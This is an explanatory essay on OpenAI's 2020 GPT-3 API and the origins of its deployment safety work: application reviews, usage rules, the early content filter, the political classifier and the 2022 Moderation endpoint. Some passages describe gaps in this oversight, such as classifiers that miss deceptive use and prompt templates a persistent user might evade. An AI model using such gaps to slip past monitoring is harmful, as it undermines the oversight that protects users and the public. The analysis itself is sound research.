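# The 2020 GPT-3 API Launch and the Origins of Product-Driven Safety Work at OpenAI

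## OpenAI before the API, and the claim about 2020

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and had no product of its own for its first four and a half years. In June 2020, it opened a service that let outside developers send text to a language model named GPT-3 and get text back. In an end-of-year update, OpenAI (2020) called the service its first commercial product. The company introduced rules for customers, reviews of their applications, monitoring for abuse and filters on the text at launch or soon after. By the end of the year, several senior staff were leaving to start another lab, Anthropic.

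A simple reading of those events is that selling a product turned safety into practical, everyday work at OpenAI, and that the company's safety work before 2020 had other causes. Whether that is right depends on what OpenAI was doing before the launch and on what it means for a product to "drive" safety work.

### The company in early 2020

Most of the staff worked for OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that OpenAI had formed in March 2019 and that the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors could earn a return only up to a ceiling, 100 times their stake in the first round, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019), announcing the new company, gave money as the reason: it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise capital and still serve its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements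 that put the mission ahead of their returns. Where the two conflicted, only board members without a financial stake could vote. (In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with the one that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes, a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation.)

OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019, working on capabilities, safety and policy. It therefore had people working on safety more than a year before it had anything to sell. Its 2018 Charter had also committed it to doing "the research required to make AGI safe", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

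In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would work on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to figure out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. That position lasted fifteen months, though it was already under some strain in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its technology to cover its costs.

Almost everything known about OpenAI's reasons in this period comes from OpenAI, which makes it hard to date a change of motive. The company's posts are good evidence of what it did and when, but weaker evidence of why. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a profile of the lab in *MIT Technology Review*, after three days in its office. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that Hao found "a misalignment"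 between what the company said in public and how it operated in private.

### GPT-3 and the API

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts what comes after a given stretch of text. Repeating the prediction produces a continuation of any length. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a large body of text well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had less than a hundredth as many.

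GPT-3 was commercially interesting because a user could give it a task by typing it. The usual method in 2020 was to train a general model further on thousands of examples of a single task. One of the paper's illustrations is a prompt that contains an instruction to translate English into French, a completed example or two ("sea otter", "loutre de mer") and then the word "cheese". The natural continuation is "fromage". On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% when the prompt also included one worked example, and 71.2% with more examples, all without any change to its parameters. The same ability that let it draft advertising copy on request could also be used to draft disinformation. Brown and colleagues found that human evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from ones written by people, and they discussed possible misuse in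 the paper.

The other half of the product was the interface. An API (application programming interface) is a set procedure for one piece of software to query another. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, gives the example of Google Maps. Uber can use an API to build Google's navigation into its own app without seeing the navigation algorithms. OpenAI's API was very simple. The launch post (OpenAI, 2020) described it as "text in, text out": the developer's program sent a prompt, the model ran on OpenAI's side, and a completion came back.

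The developer therefore never held a copy of the model, and most of the safeguards of 2020 depended on that. A lab that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back or know what people do with them. If every request has to pass through its servers instead, the lab can read the requests, refuse some of them and close a customer's account. Shevlane's chapter *Structured access* (2022) named this kind of arrangement, in which people use a system controlled by the lab that built it, and treated GPT-3 as an early example.

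The API seems to have begun as an internal research tool. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that it started around January 2020, because the lab learned more about its large models when more of its staff could try them. The idea of selling it came soon afterwards, and the employee mentioned the Microsoft agreement as "a slight incentive" to make some money. This is one person's recollection, though nothing in OpenAI's own account contradicts it. OpenAI publicly gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the model. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could start with few users and widen access over time.

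### Two kinds of safety work

"Safety" covered two different activities at OpenAI, and the argument about 2020 goes wrong quickly if they run together.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, whether or not there is a product. Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that is told to minimise the number of dirty surfaces and might meet that goal by not looking for dirt. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one response to this problem. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips of its movements and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. An algorithm then found the scoring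 rule that best explained the person's choices, trained the robot to score well under that rule, and selected the most uncertain pairs for the person to judge next. The training took around 900 judgements and less than an hour of the person's time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. The project had no customers and no service to protect, and OpenAI called it representative of its safety team's work.

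Deployment safety is work to prevent harm from a model that people are already using or are about to use. One example is the production review that OpenAI required in 2020 before a developer's application could go live. OpenAI asked, among other things, how open-ended the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and who the end users would be. The review did not change GPT-3 itself.

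The claim that "the API created OpenAI's safety work" may be roughly right about deployment safety, such as reviews of customers' applications, but plainly wrong about alignment research, which can go on for years without a deployed product. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described training a simulated robot to do a backflip from human feedback in 2017, three years before the API launched.

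### The dividing-line claim

The claim at issue, called the dividing-line claim here, is that product demand drove OpenAI's safety work from 2020 on, but not before. Writers on the company's history have made a weaker claim, that the API was a turning point for the company. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026), for example, describes the decision to offer GPT-3 through an API as a pivotal fork, which OpenAI framed as a matter of safety and which had large commercial consequences. This claim is weaker because a company can change its business without changing what drives its safety work.

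The dividing-line claim has three parts, and each could fail separately:

1. Before June 2020, little of OpenAI's safety work was product-driven. Evidence that commercial plans already shaped the work in 2019 would count against this.
2. After June 2020, much of it was. Here the word "much" matters, because a handful of application reviewers beside a large and independent research programme would not be enough.
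3. The API caused the change. This is the hardest part to establish. Worry about misuse might have produced both the API and the safeguards around it, and OpenAI's third reason for choosing an API points that way. A model as capable as GPT-3 might also have called for more precautions than GPT-2 however OpenAI had released it.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) offers some evidence on the first two parts of the claim. It tracked the vocabulary of 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that "safe" and related words appeared 121 times in 2019, 27 times in 2020, 24 times in 2021, 64 times in 2022 and 384 times in 2023. Mentions therefore fell by more than three quarters in the year the API launched, and the articles don't show that it set off a wave of safety work. However, these are yearly totals, so they depend partly on how much OpenAI published. They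 also cover only the News and Research sections of the site, which would not record daily work such as reviewing developers' applications. Even a perfect measure of the amount of safety work would not show what caused it. The counts are a reason to doubt that safety work jumped suddenly in 2020, but they support little beyond that.

### What "product-driven" can mean

Much of the disagreement over the date comes from the term "product-driven", which can refer to three causes.

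The first is customer demand, where customers ask for the safety work. A company that wants to put GPT-3 in front of its users may ask for a filter because it does not want the model to insult them. The second is operational need, where running the service requires the work whether or not any customer wants it. The third is the revenue motive, where OpenAI does the work because it expects to earn more.

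A safeguard can be product-driven in one of these senses but not in another. OpenAI put rate limits on the API, which restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the limits were meant to curb spam and misleading content, and they also helped customers control their spending. They were product-driven in the operational sense, since OpenAI had no requests to limit until it ran a service that people could flood with them. They were not a response to customer demand. OpenAI listed the help with spending among the "unexpected" benefits, and it would have expected that benefit if customers had asked for it. A cap on usage would, if anything, reduce revenue in the short run.

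The motive is less clear in other cases. When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for the API, it said progress with safeguards had made this possible. Safeguards that let a company admit more customers can increase its revenue, so a revenue motive is plausible, but the announcement does not state one. Revenue can also fund safety work without being the motive for it. OpenAI said from the start that income from the API would help pay for safety work, but that income could pay for work that had nothing to do with the product.

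The answer depends largely on which sense is meant. In the operational sense, the first part of the dividing-line claim is true almost by definition, because before June 2020 OpenAI had no service of its own that could require anything. In the customer sense, the claim needs evidence of actual requests, and there may have been few even after the launch. The revenue sense is the hardest to reconcile with any date in 2020, because a company can act on expected income long before it has a product to sell.

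There are four views on when product-driven safety work began at OpenAI. The first is that it began in 2020, because the API obliged OpenAI to write rules, review applications and watch for abuse in a way it had never had to before. The second is that it began in 2019, when OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and then accepted investment from Microsoft. The third is that it began in 2022 with products for the mass public, since the 2020 API was small by comparison and had a waiting list. The fourth is that there is no single starting date, because alignment research and deployment safety had different causes and ran on different schedules.

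### Timeline, 2016–2022

- **21 June 2016:** OpenAI announces *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with Google Brain, Berkeley and Stanford researchers.
- **13 June 2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind publish their method for learning from human preferences.
- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a smaller version.
- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP.
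- **22 July 2019:** OpenAI announces a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.
- **May 2020:** Brown and colleagues publish the GPT-3 paper.
- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI launches the API in private beta.
- **29 December 2020:** OpenAI announces the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research.
- **18 November 2021:** OpenAI removes the API's waiting list.
- **January 2022:** OpenAI makes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, the API's default.
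- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

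## The case for 2020: rules and reviews for API customers

People who date product-driven safety work to 2020 can point out that the GPT-3 API created a job nobody at OpenAI had before. Staff had to decide which outside developers' applications could go live, and write the rules for those decisions. With GPT-2, OpenAI mainly had to decide when to publish each version of the model, but with the API it had to make decisions about each new customer for as long as the service ran.

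### From research tool to product

Much of Shevlane's account of the API comes from two OpenAI employees, whom he gave the pseudonyms "Cameron" and "Robin". Cameron compared the internal tool of January 2020 with a chatbot that staff had earlier made from GPT-2 for Slack, the messaging service. Once colleagues thought GPT-3 might be good enough to sell, one motive was to earn some money. Cameron also mentioned that showing OpenAI could make money would help its relationship with Microsoft.

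Safety is not among the motives in that recollection. Robin instead described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2", meaning the problem of sharing a model without losing control of it. Both accounts may be right, since people in one company can support a decision for different reasons. Shevlane does not try to settle the question, but allows that OpenAI may have chosen the API mainly as a business strategy, with the protection against misuse as a bonus.

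Meanwhile, the researchers were trying to avoid publicity for GPT-3. Cameron told Shevlane that they delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and then wrote "a really big, dull paper", because they worried about the effects of drawing attention to progress towards AGI. OpenAI published no blog post with it. But OpenAI needed publicity to sell the API, and the API's early users soon undid this precaution by making GPT-3 famous. Google searches for the model peaked in the week of 19–25 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper, as users posted demonstrations of it writing working software.

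OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had therefore filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. As a result, OpenAI had to rely more on rules and reviews to limit toxic output.

OpenAI publicly gave two reasons for having a product. The first was to make money for its mission. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money in order to make more movies. The second was to learn from working with customers what went wrong in practice, because OpenAI expected the safe deployment of powerful AI to be "hard to get right".

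The second reason would make the product a method of safety research. OpenAI had a commercial interest in believing this, since the product was its first source of sales. But if OpenAI was learning from its customers, its rules should have changed as they used the service, and an outsider can check whether that happened.

### What changed between June and September 2020

OpenAI changed the rules within about three months. Its launch post of 11 June included a list of questions and answers, which it revised on 18 September. A blog's copy from 31 July preserves the earlier wording. The copy is probably close to what OpenAI first published, because VentureBeat quoted several of the same sentences on launch day, including those on bias and usage guidelines.

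OpenAI gave the same reasons in both versions for selling access and for not publishing the model, but its answer about misuse is very different. In the earlier version, OpenAI promised to cut off uses that caused physical or mental harm, such as harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It had individually vetted the users of its private beta and was still "developing usage guidelines with users". It did not mention any review of applications.

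By September, OpenAI had written its usage guidelines, limited access to "approved customers and use cases", and introduced a mandatory production review. It had also expanded its grounds for cutting off a customer beyond uses that caused harm, to include uses intended to cause harm and applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

The clause about guardrails matters most. Under the June terms, OpenAI mainly considered whether it could trust the customer. By September, it was judging the design of the application and expected developers to take responsibility for what their users did. An honest developer with a useful application could therefore lose API access because strangers might abuse the application.

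OpenAI did not explain the change, and it may have started reviewing applications before it said so. Growing demand is a likely cause. At launch, the API had a short list of pilot customers, including the search company Algolia, the study-card company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. By 22 September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020). Each approved developer might have thousands of users, and vetting the developer would reveal little about them. The change was product-driven work in the operational sense and is some of the best evidence for 2020.

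### How the production review worked

Developers could experiment before the review, but OpenAI had to approve every application before it went live (Tingiris, 2021). *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris's guide for developers, defines "live" in its section *Going live* as having more than five people, including colleagues, receive the API's output. A developer who launched without approval could lose the API key, the code that identifies a customer's requests, without warning.

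The threshold applied even to uses that sound harmless. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called Cents asked whether a program that only formatted documents needed approval, and another user asked about a search tool that generated no text. The reply was that any application serving more than five people, including a search tool, needed a review.

The application form asked for contact details, a link to the developer's LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, a description of the use and, according to *Exploring GPT-3*, plans for growth. Growth plans are relevant to risk because a flaw does more damage in an application with a million users than in one with fifty. They would also be of commercial interest to any company that charges by usage.

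OpenAI then evaluated the application by asking questions such as these:

1. Is this a currently supported use case?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. How does the developer plan to address potential misuse?
5. Who are the end users?

The usage guidelines sorted applications into three groups to show which uses OpenAI supported. According to *Structured access*, OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on social media posts. By early 2022, according to Shevlane, the guidelines also ruled out political applications, adult content, targeted advertising and the use of GPT-3 with people in high-stakes settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. They also required some honesty about the source of the text. In the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a developer named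 Harish learned that an application did not have to name GPT-3 but could not mislead people into thinking a human had written the replies.

OpenAI called an application "open-ended" if it let people generate large amounts of customisable text from any prompt, with nothing to slow them down. The extreme case is a website that passes whatever a visitor types straight to GPT-3. Approving such a site would defeat the purpose of the review, because visitors could use it for anything the guidelines prohibited.

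Developers could improve their chances of approval by adding constraints. They could keep a human in the loop to read the text before anyone acted on it or published it. They could also add limits on the length of the input or output, limits on the topic, text filters, active monitoring and restrictions on who could use the application. Shevlane found that OpenAI's reviewers sometimes asked developers to add user logins, which let a developer connect abuse to an account and close it.

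Most of these constraints make misuse slower or easier to trace, but not impossible, and OpenAI chose some of them on little evidence. It capped the length of generated text because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. When it later ran a pilot with longer outputs, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke its rules, and it came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. This supports OpenAI's claim that it would learn from deployment, but it also means that for a time OpenAI's review process rewarded developers for a restriction that did very little.

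### Two invented applications

Suppose two developers apply in late 2020. One has built a help page for a museum, and the other has built a website called Write Anything, which consists of a blank text box and a button. The table shows how each might fare under OpenAI's published criteria.

| Question | Museum help page | Write Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Yes. It answers questions from a list of facts that the museum's staff wrote. | Doubtful. Its uses include banned ones, such as spam. |
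| Open-ended? | No. It covers tickets, opening hours and exhibits, in at most 60 words. | Yes. It accepts any prompt and returns up to 1,000 words. |
| Risky? | Slightly. A wrong opening time spoils someone's afternoon. | Very. Visitors could produce fake reviews, propaganda or abuse in bulk. |
| Plan for misuse? | It declines other subjects, and staff read a sample of replies each week. | A line in the terms of service forbids misuse. |
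| End users? | People planning a visit. | Anyone, without a login. |

The museum would probably get approval. Tingiris built a similar tool that answered questions from a prepared file. *Exploring GPT-3* concluded from the guidelines that it was "almost-always approvable", though approval was not guaranteed.

The museum's developer can keep GPT-3 on the subject without changing the model. The application inserts each visitor's question into a fixed template. The template begins with several questions about the museum and their answers, then an unrelated question and a polite refusal. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so a visitor who asks for a campaign speech should get a refusal too. *Structured access* describes this technique for a chatbot that discusses only mathematics, which OpenAI's documentation suggested would be acceptable. The method relies on the model generalising from a few examples,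 and a persistent visitor might get around it. Shevlane learned from Robin that OpenAI could at least check automatically that every request began with the promised template.

Write Anything would probably fail the review, but its developer could return with a narrower version, such as one that writes product descriptions for online shops, requires an account, stops at 150 words and leaves the shopkeeper to edit and publish the result. This version would meet the published criteria much better. The review would have reduced the risk by changing what people could easily do with GPT-3, although the model would still be as capable of producing propaganda as before.

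OpenAI continued to check applications after approving them. Robin described a standing meeting where staff from policy, safety and other teams discussed problems with the API. They sometimes got test accounts from a developer and tried to misuse the application themselves. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, more than 300 applications were using the model. That is only slightly more than one per day since the launch, few enough for people to review individually. This count excludes any applications that OpenAI turned down.

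### Did running the service require a review?

The review was clearly part of running the service, but it is less clear whether the service needed it. Robin told Shevlane that, as far as he knew, companies with APIs rarely had such "hands-on oversight" of how customers used them. If selling access to software made reviews unavoidable, they would have been common, so part of the explanation must lie in something particular to OpenAI, such as GPT-3's wide range of abilities or staff members' existing worries about misuse.

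OpenAI also kept the API after it dropped the review. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. From 9 November 2022, they no longer had to register their applications, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

The operational argument therefore supports a somewhat weaker claim, that a company letting thousands of strangers use a powerful model needs some way to find and stop abuse. Reviewing each application in advance was one way to do that, and it suited a period when applications were few and automated checks were immature. OpenAI still requires prior approval for some cases that resemble Write Anything. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, a service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs permission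 first, but an application that only uses a model for its own features does not.

### Judging uses instead of models

Shevlane offers a theory of why the API changed the nature of safety work as well as increasing the amount. He starts from a problem with publishing any general-purpose model. The same parameters can draft a sales letter or a fraudulent one, and no part of the file contains only the harmful ability. Microsoft's researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. *Structured access* points out that people then couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

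An API avoids this choice because customers use the model without having a copy of it. The lab can let them write sales letters with the model but forbid them to use it for fraud. Shevlane calls this "risk disaggregation". A lab that publishes a model has to weigh all its good and bad uses together, whereas a lab with an API can consider each proposed use separately.

His other main point is that a lab can reverse decisions about API access. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge wrote that people usually learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far to withdraw. An API helps because the lab can see what developers propose and what they do, and can shut off a use that turns out badly. A lab that publishes a model in stages can only stop before the next stage.

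OpenAI's commercial relationship with its customers gives it control over how they use the API, but also a reason to use that control sparingly. In practice, reversing a decision by banning an established use hurts the customers who built a business on it, and Shevlane notes that this discourages the lab from imposing a ban. He expects the usual result to be a compromise in which the developer changes the application and keeps access.

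The control lasts only until people can download an equally good model. Shevlane attributes much of this control to the cost of training GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent, released a version with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. OpenAI's model was by then almost two years old and still about nine times larger. Cameron had thought the lead would last "a year, at best". OpenAI also had to stop customers from training a copy on GPT-3's outputs. By default, the API showed only the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and it capped each customer's usage.

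Shevlane argues that the API "creates demand for a more elaborate picture of the model's risks". He observes that OpenAI's discussion of GPT-2 had centred on fake text spreading across the internet. The GPT-3 guidelines treated many other uses as risky, including sorting tweets by political sentiment, extracting personal information from data, diagnosing illness and writing articles to rank well in search engines. In his view, a lab with only crude controls has little use for a detailed analysis of risk. If it can only decide whether to publish the model, knowing that medical summaries are riskier than recipe summaries does not help. It needs to know this once it can permit one and refuse the other.

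This demand came from OpenAI's own decisions rather than from customers asking for safety. It is also hard to separate from other causes. Shevlane names two: GPT-3 could do more than GPT-2, and OpenAI had had longer to think. He answers the first by noting that GPT-2 could probably have done many of the things on the new list. The second is harder to dismiss, although the later history of the guidelines fits his explanation. According to the changelog, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses. A company is likely to add such details when developers keep asking for particular things.

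Cameron found it very hard to write fine distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable uses of GPT-3 into legal terms. He told Shevlane, as an example, that OpenAI did not mind if Shevlane showed GPT-3 to friends or quoted it in a paper, but would have minded if he had put it on a screen at a public talk in London and asked it about Mohammed.

*Structured access* acknowledges the criticism that letting the developer draw these distinctions concentrates power in a company that may have a commercial interest in how they are drawn. Shevlane replies that governments could set the terms of access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. No such outside authority governed the production review. OpenAI wrote and applied the rules, and it collected the fees from the applications it approved.

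### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, four days after it published the new account of its reviews, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI's announcement did not. Both companies said that the API would continue. GeekWire reported that other companies could still use GPT-3 through the API, but that only Microsoft would have access to the model's code and the advances behind it.

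The deal with Microsoft is hard to explain if concern about misuse was the only reason for the arrangement. OpenAI had argued that keeping the model behind its own interface was "inherently safer" because it could adjust access later, but a licensee with the code does not need to use that interface. Neither company described a production review for Microsoft's products. The licence did not make the reviews pointless, since a contract can limit what Microsoft does, and a single large company with a reputation to protect is a smaller risk than thousands of unknown developers. But it suggests that OpenAI would relax the arrangement for a sufficiently important partner. Money, OpenAI's first stated reason for commercialising the model, explains the licence more easily.

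### Risks that an API cannot contain

Shevlane also raises an objection to his own favourable view of the API. He compares OpenAI to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them somewhere else. OpenAI wrote detailed rules about what customers did with GPT-3 because it could control that, but it could not control what other laboratories learned from its published research.

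The research may have mattered more than the API. The GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's related work on "scaling laws", which measured how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters, showed other laboratories a way to build stronger systems. Several Chinese groups later trained similar models. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage GPT-3 did came from publishing the paper. The percentage is rhetorical, but production reviews could not stop rival laboratories from using the published findings.

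OpenAI's staff did consider this risk. They delayed the GPT-3 paper and the work on scaling laws, and Robin said they routinely asked what effects a paper might have. Those discussions tended to stay abstract, with plausible arguments on each side and little evidence to decide between them, but the API gave the company a steady supply of concrete cases.

The objection partly supports the claim that 2020 was a dividing line. If labs work on the risks they can control, then the API added a review process and also changed which risks OpenAI studied. But the same reasoning limits the claim to deployment safety. Worries about AGI had already led the researchers to hold back the GPT-3 paper, before OpenAI had any customers to review.

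## The case for 2020: monitoring misuse and filtering content

The production review judged an application mostly by what its developer said it would do. To find out how people used the application afterwards, OpenAI had to examine the text going into and out of GPT-3. By March 2021 the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Shevlane points out that this is far too much for staff to read. OpenAI therefore needed software to do most of the reading. This need had not arisen with GPT-2, because people could run it on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see the text.

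### What OpenAI could see

Every request passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company had access to the prompt and the completion, and the API key identified the developer's account. Cameron told Shevlane that the company tried to monitor this text in a "privacy-centric way" and only for safety.

OpenAI could not see how people used a completion once the API had returned it. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at UC Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. Porr had no access to the API, so a PhD student ran the prompts. For each post Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the opening sentences, chose from five to ten completions and barely edited the result. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. OpenAI had not stepped in by the time Porr tired of the experiment and ended it after two weeks.

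OpenAI could detect little from the text, since a post about productivity is harmless in itself. The deception was in publishing it without saying that a machine had written it. Alexis, another of Shevlane's interviewees, thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news and secretly run a fake-news operation on the same account. A classifier that checks only the text will miss this kind of misuse, however accurate it is.

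### How the early content filter worked

In its June 2020 launch post, OpenAI said it was building tools to help customers "better control the content our API returns", according to Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020). One such tool was a free content filter, available by April 2021 at the latest. OpenAI listed it among the year's improvements when it ended the waiting list that November. According to Cameron, the thinking behind such tools was that if most developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", OpenAI could extend its control by offering them safety tools that also helped with their own goals.

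The filter checked text that GPT-3 had already written:

1. The developer's program received a completion from GPT-3 but did not yet show it to anyone.
2. The program put the completion between a marker for the end of a text and the word "Label:", and sent the whole thing to the filter as a new prompt.
3. The filter, which was itself a language model, predicted the next token. The program asked for a single token and turned the randomness down to zero, so the answer was normally one digit.
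4. The program checked how probable that digit was and decided whether to show the completion.

A forum tutorial, *Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, explains the digits. A 0 meant the text was safe. A 1 meant it was sensitive, for example because it touched on politics, religion, race or nationality. A 2 meant it was unsafe, which covered profane, hateful or sexually explicit language and harmful portrayals of groups of people. The tutorial's test sentence, "What religion are you?", got a 1.

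A program was supposed to accept a label of 2 (unsafe) only if the filter gave it a probability of at least about 70%. The filter returned the natural logarithm of each label's probability, and OpenAI's sample code set the threshold at −0.355, since e<sup>−0.355</sup> is about 0.70. If the filter gave 60% to unsafe, 25% to sensitive and 15% to safe, the program would drop the 2, because the logarithm of 0.60 is about −0.51, and use the more probable of the other two labels, sensitive. If the filter returned anything other than one of the three label digits, the program treated the text as unsafe.

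The cut-off was sharp, and developers found it confusing. In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, a developer had asked GPT-3 for a list of animals, and the content filter returned a 2 with a log probability of −0.35437, or 70.16%. The threshold was 70.12%, so a list of bees, mice and ducks counted as unsafe by less than 0.05 percentage points. The first reply got the rule backwards, telling the developer that the list was fine because the number was above the threshold, and another user corrected it.

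OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the thread *Other languages and unsafe completions*, generally recommended not showing end users any completion labelled 2. The program could request another one from GPT-3 instead. At least some applications had to use the filter to prevent unsafe completions, according to a requirement that a company founder quoted in *Applying the content filter*. The founder, who was not a programmer, had read that the maximum length should be one token and worried that GPT-3 would now answer in single words, but the setting applied only to the filter's label. This confusion shows a weakness in the design: each developer had to add the filter as a separate step, and some did not understand it.

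The filter also produced many false alarms. It flagged a Romanian developer's harmless text as unsafe, probably because the Romanian word for "how" is "cum". Zong and Krishnamachari (2022), in *A Survey on GPT-3*, reported a high rate of false positives and gave the example of a positive text containing the word "lesbian". A reply on OpenAI's behalf in the thread *How does the content filter work?* said that the filter was built "to err on the side of caution". This is reasonable when a false alarm only means trying a sentence again, but less so when the same groups of people keep setting the filter off. The errors could also spread beyond the API, since *ProdRev* (2025), a project on product reviews, used the filter with the same threshold to discard reviews written by people.

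The labels mainly measured how offensive a text was. A polite email offering a fake cure for diabetes might well get a 0 because it contains no slurs or sexual content. The filter was therefore useful for sparing a company embarrassment in front of its users, but poor at finding fraud.

### The political classifier

OpenAI could not rely on customers to check for their own misuse, so it built other classifiers to screen what GPT-3 was generating. Cameron said that one of them, developed "a while ago", recognised political text. If you wanted to know whether someone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for a US presidential election, Cameron said, "you really want a political classifier".

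OpenAI did not tell Shevlane how these classifiers worked. He thought it highly likely that they were GPT models further trained for the task, since large language models had greatly improved text classification in the preceding years. If so, the progress in language models that made GPT-3 useful to propagandists also helped OpenAI find them.

Recognising politics is much easier than recognising propaganda, though. A summary of a candidate's tax plan might come from a student, a newspaper or a covert campaign. The political classifier could flag text for staff, but somebody still had to compare it with the use OpenAI had approved. If they did not match, OpenAI could cut off the developer's access or ask for changes to the application. Cameron wanted technology to do 95% of this work, as "the base of the pyramid", with people above it.

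### The Moderation endpoint of August 2022

OpenAI's next filter was much better documented. In August 2022 it released the Moderation endpoint, an address where developers could send text to be checked. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced that the service would be free for text generated through OpenAI's API, and that OpenAI did not support using it to monitor anything else. In the thread *Content-Filter JS code*, a user advised others to switch from the content filter to the new endpoint, as OpenAI's documentation suggested.

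*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for building such a system. A company that provides a model may want assurance that it will not produce content that company policy forbids. Its customers may also need control over the text, for sensitive uses such as education or to protect their brands. By 2022, then, OpenAI's own researchers were describing the work as product-driven, motivated by both operational need and customer demand.

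The new classifier replaced the single scale from safe to unsafe with separate scores for sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It had three more for the most severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI also specified that sex education and quoting hate speech to discuss it were acceptable. The endpoint launched without the harassment score, which still needed work.

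None of the eight scores covers spam, fraud or political manipulation. The endpoint was a more precise version of the content filter, but it still did not cover most of the misuse that the political classifier was meant to find.

The main technical problem was that harmful text was rare in ordinary use. Among the prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. Collecting a hundred examples of self-harm at random would mean reading about 250,000 prompts. OpenAI addressed this with active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose the examples that people label next.

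Each round began with a large random sample of customers' text, with personal information masked. OpenAI says that every customer whose data it used had consented and could opt out. The current classifier scored the sample. OpenAI then picked some texts at random, some that scored high for a harmful category and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, and OpenAI trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset.

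To test the method, Markov and colleagues began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from the API and chose about 2,000 for labelling. They then repeated the experiment, choosing texts at random. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

| Category | Share of random samples | Share with active learning | Score on customers' text |
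|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.621 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.453 |

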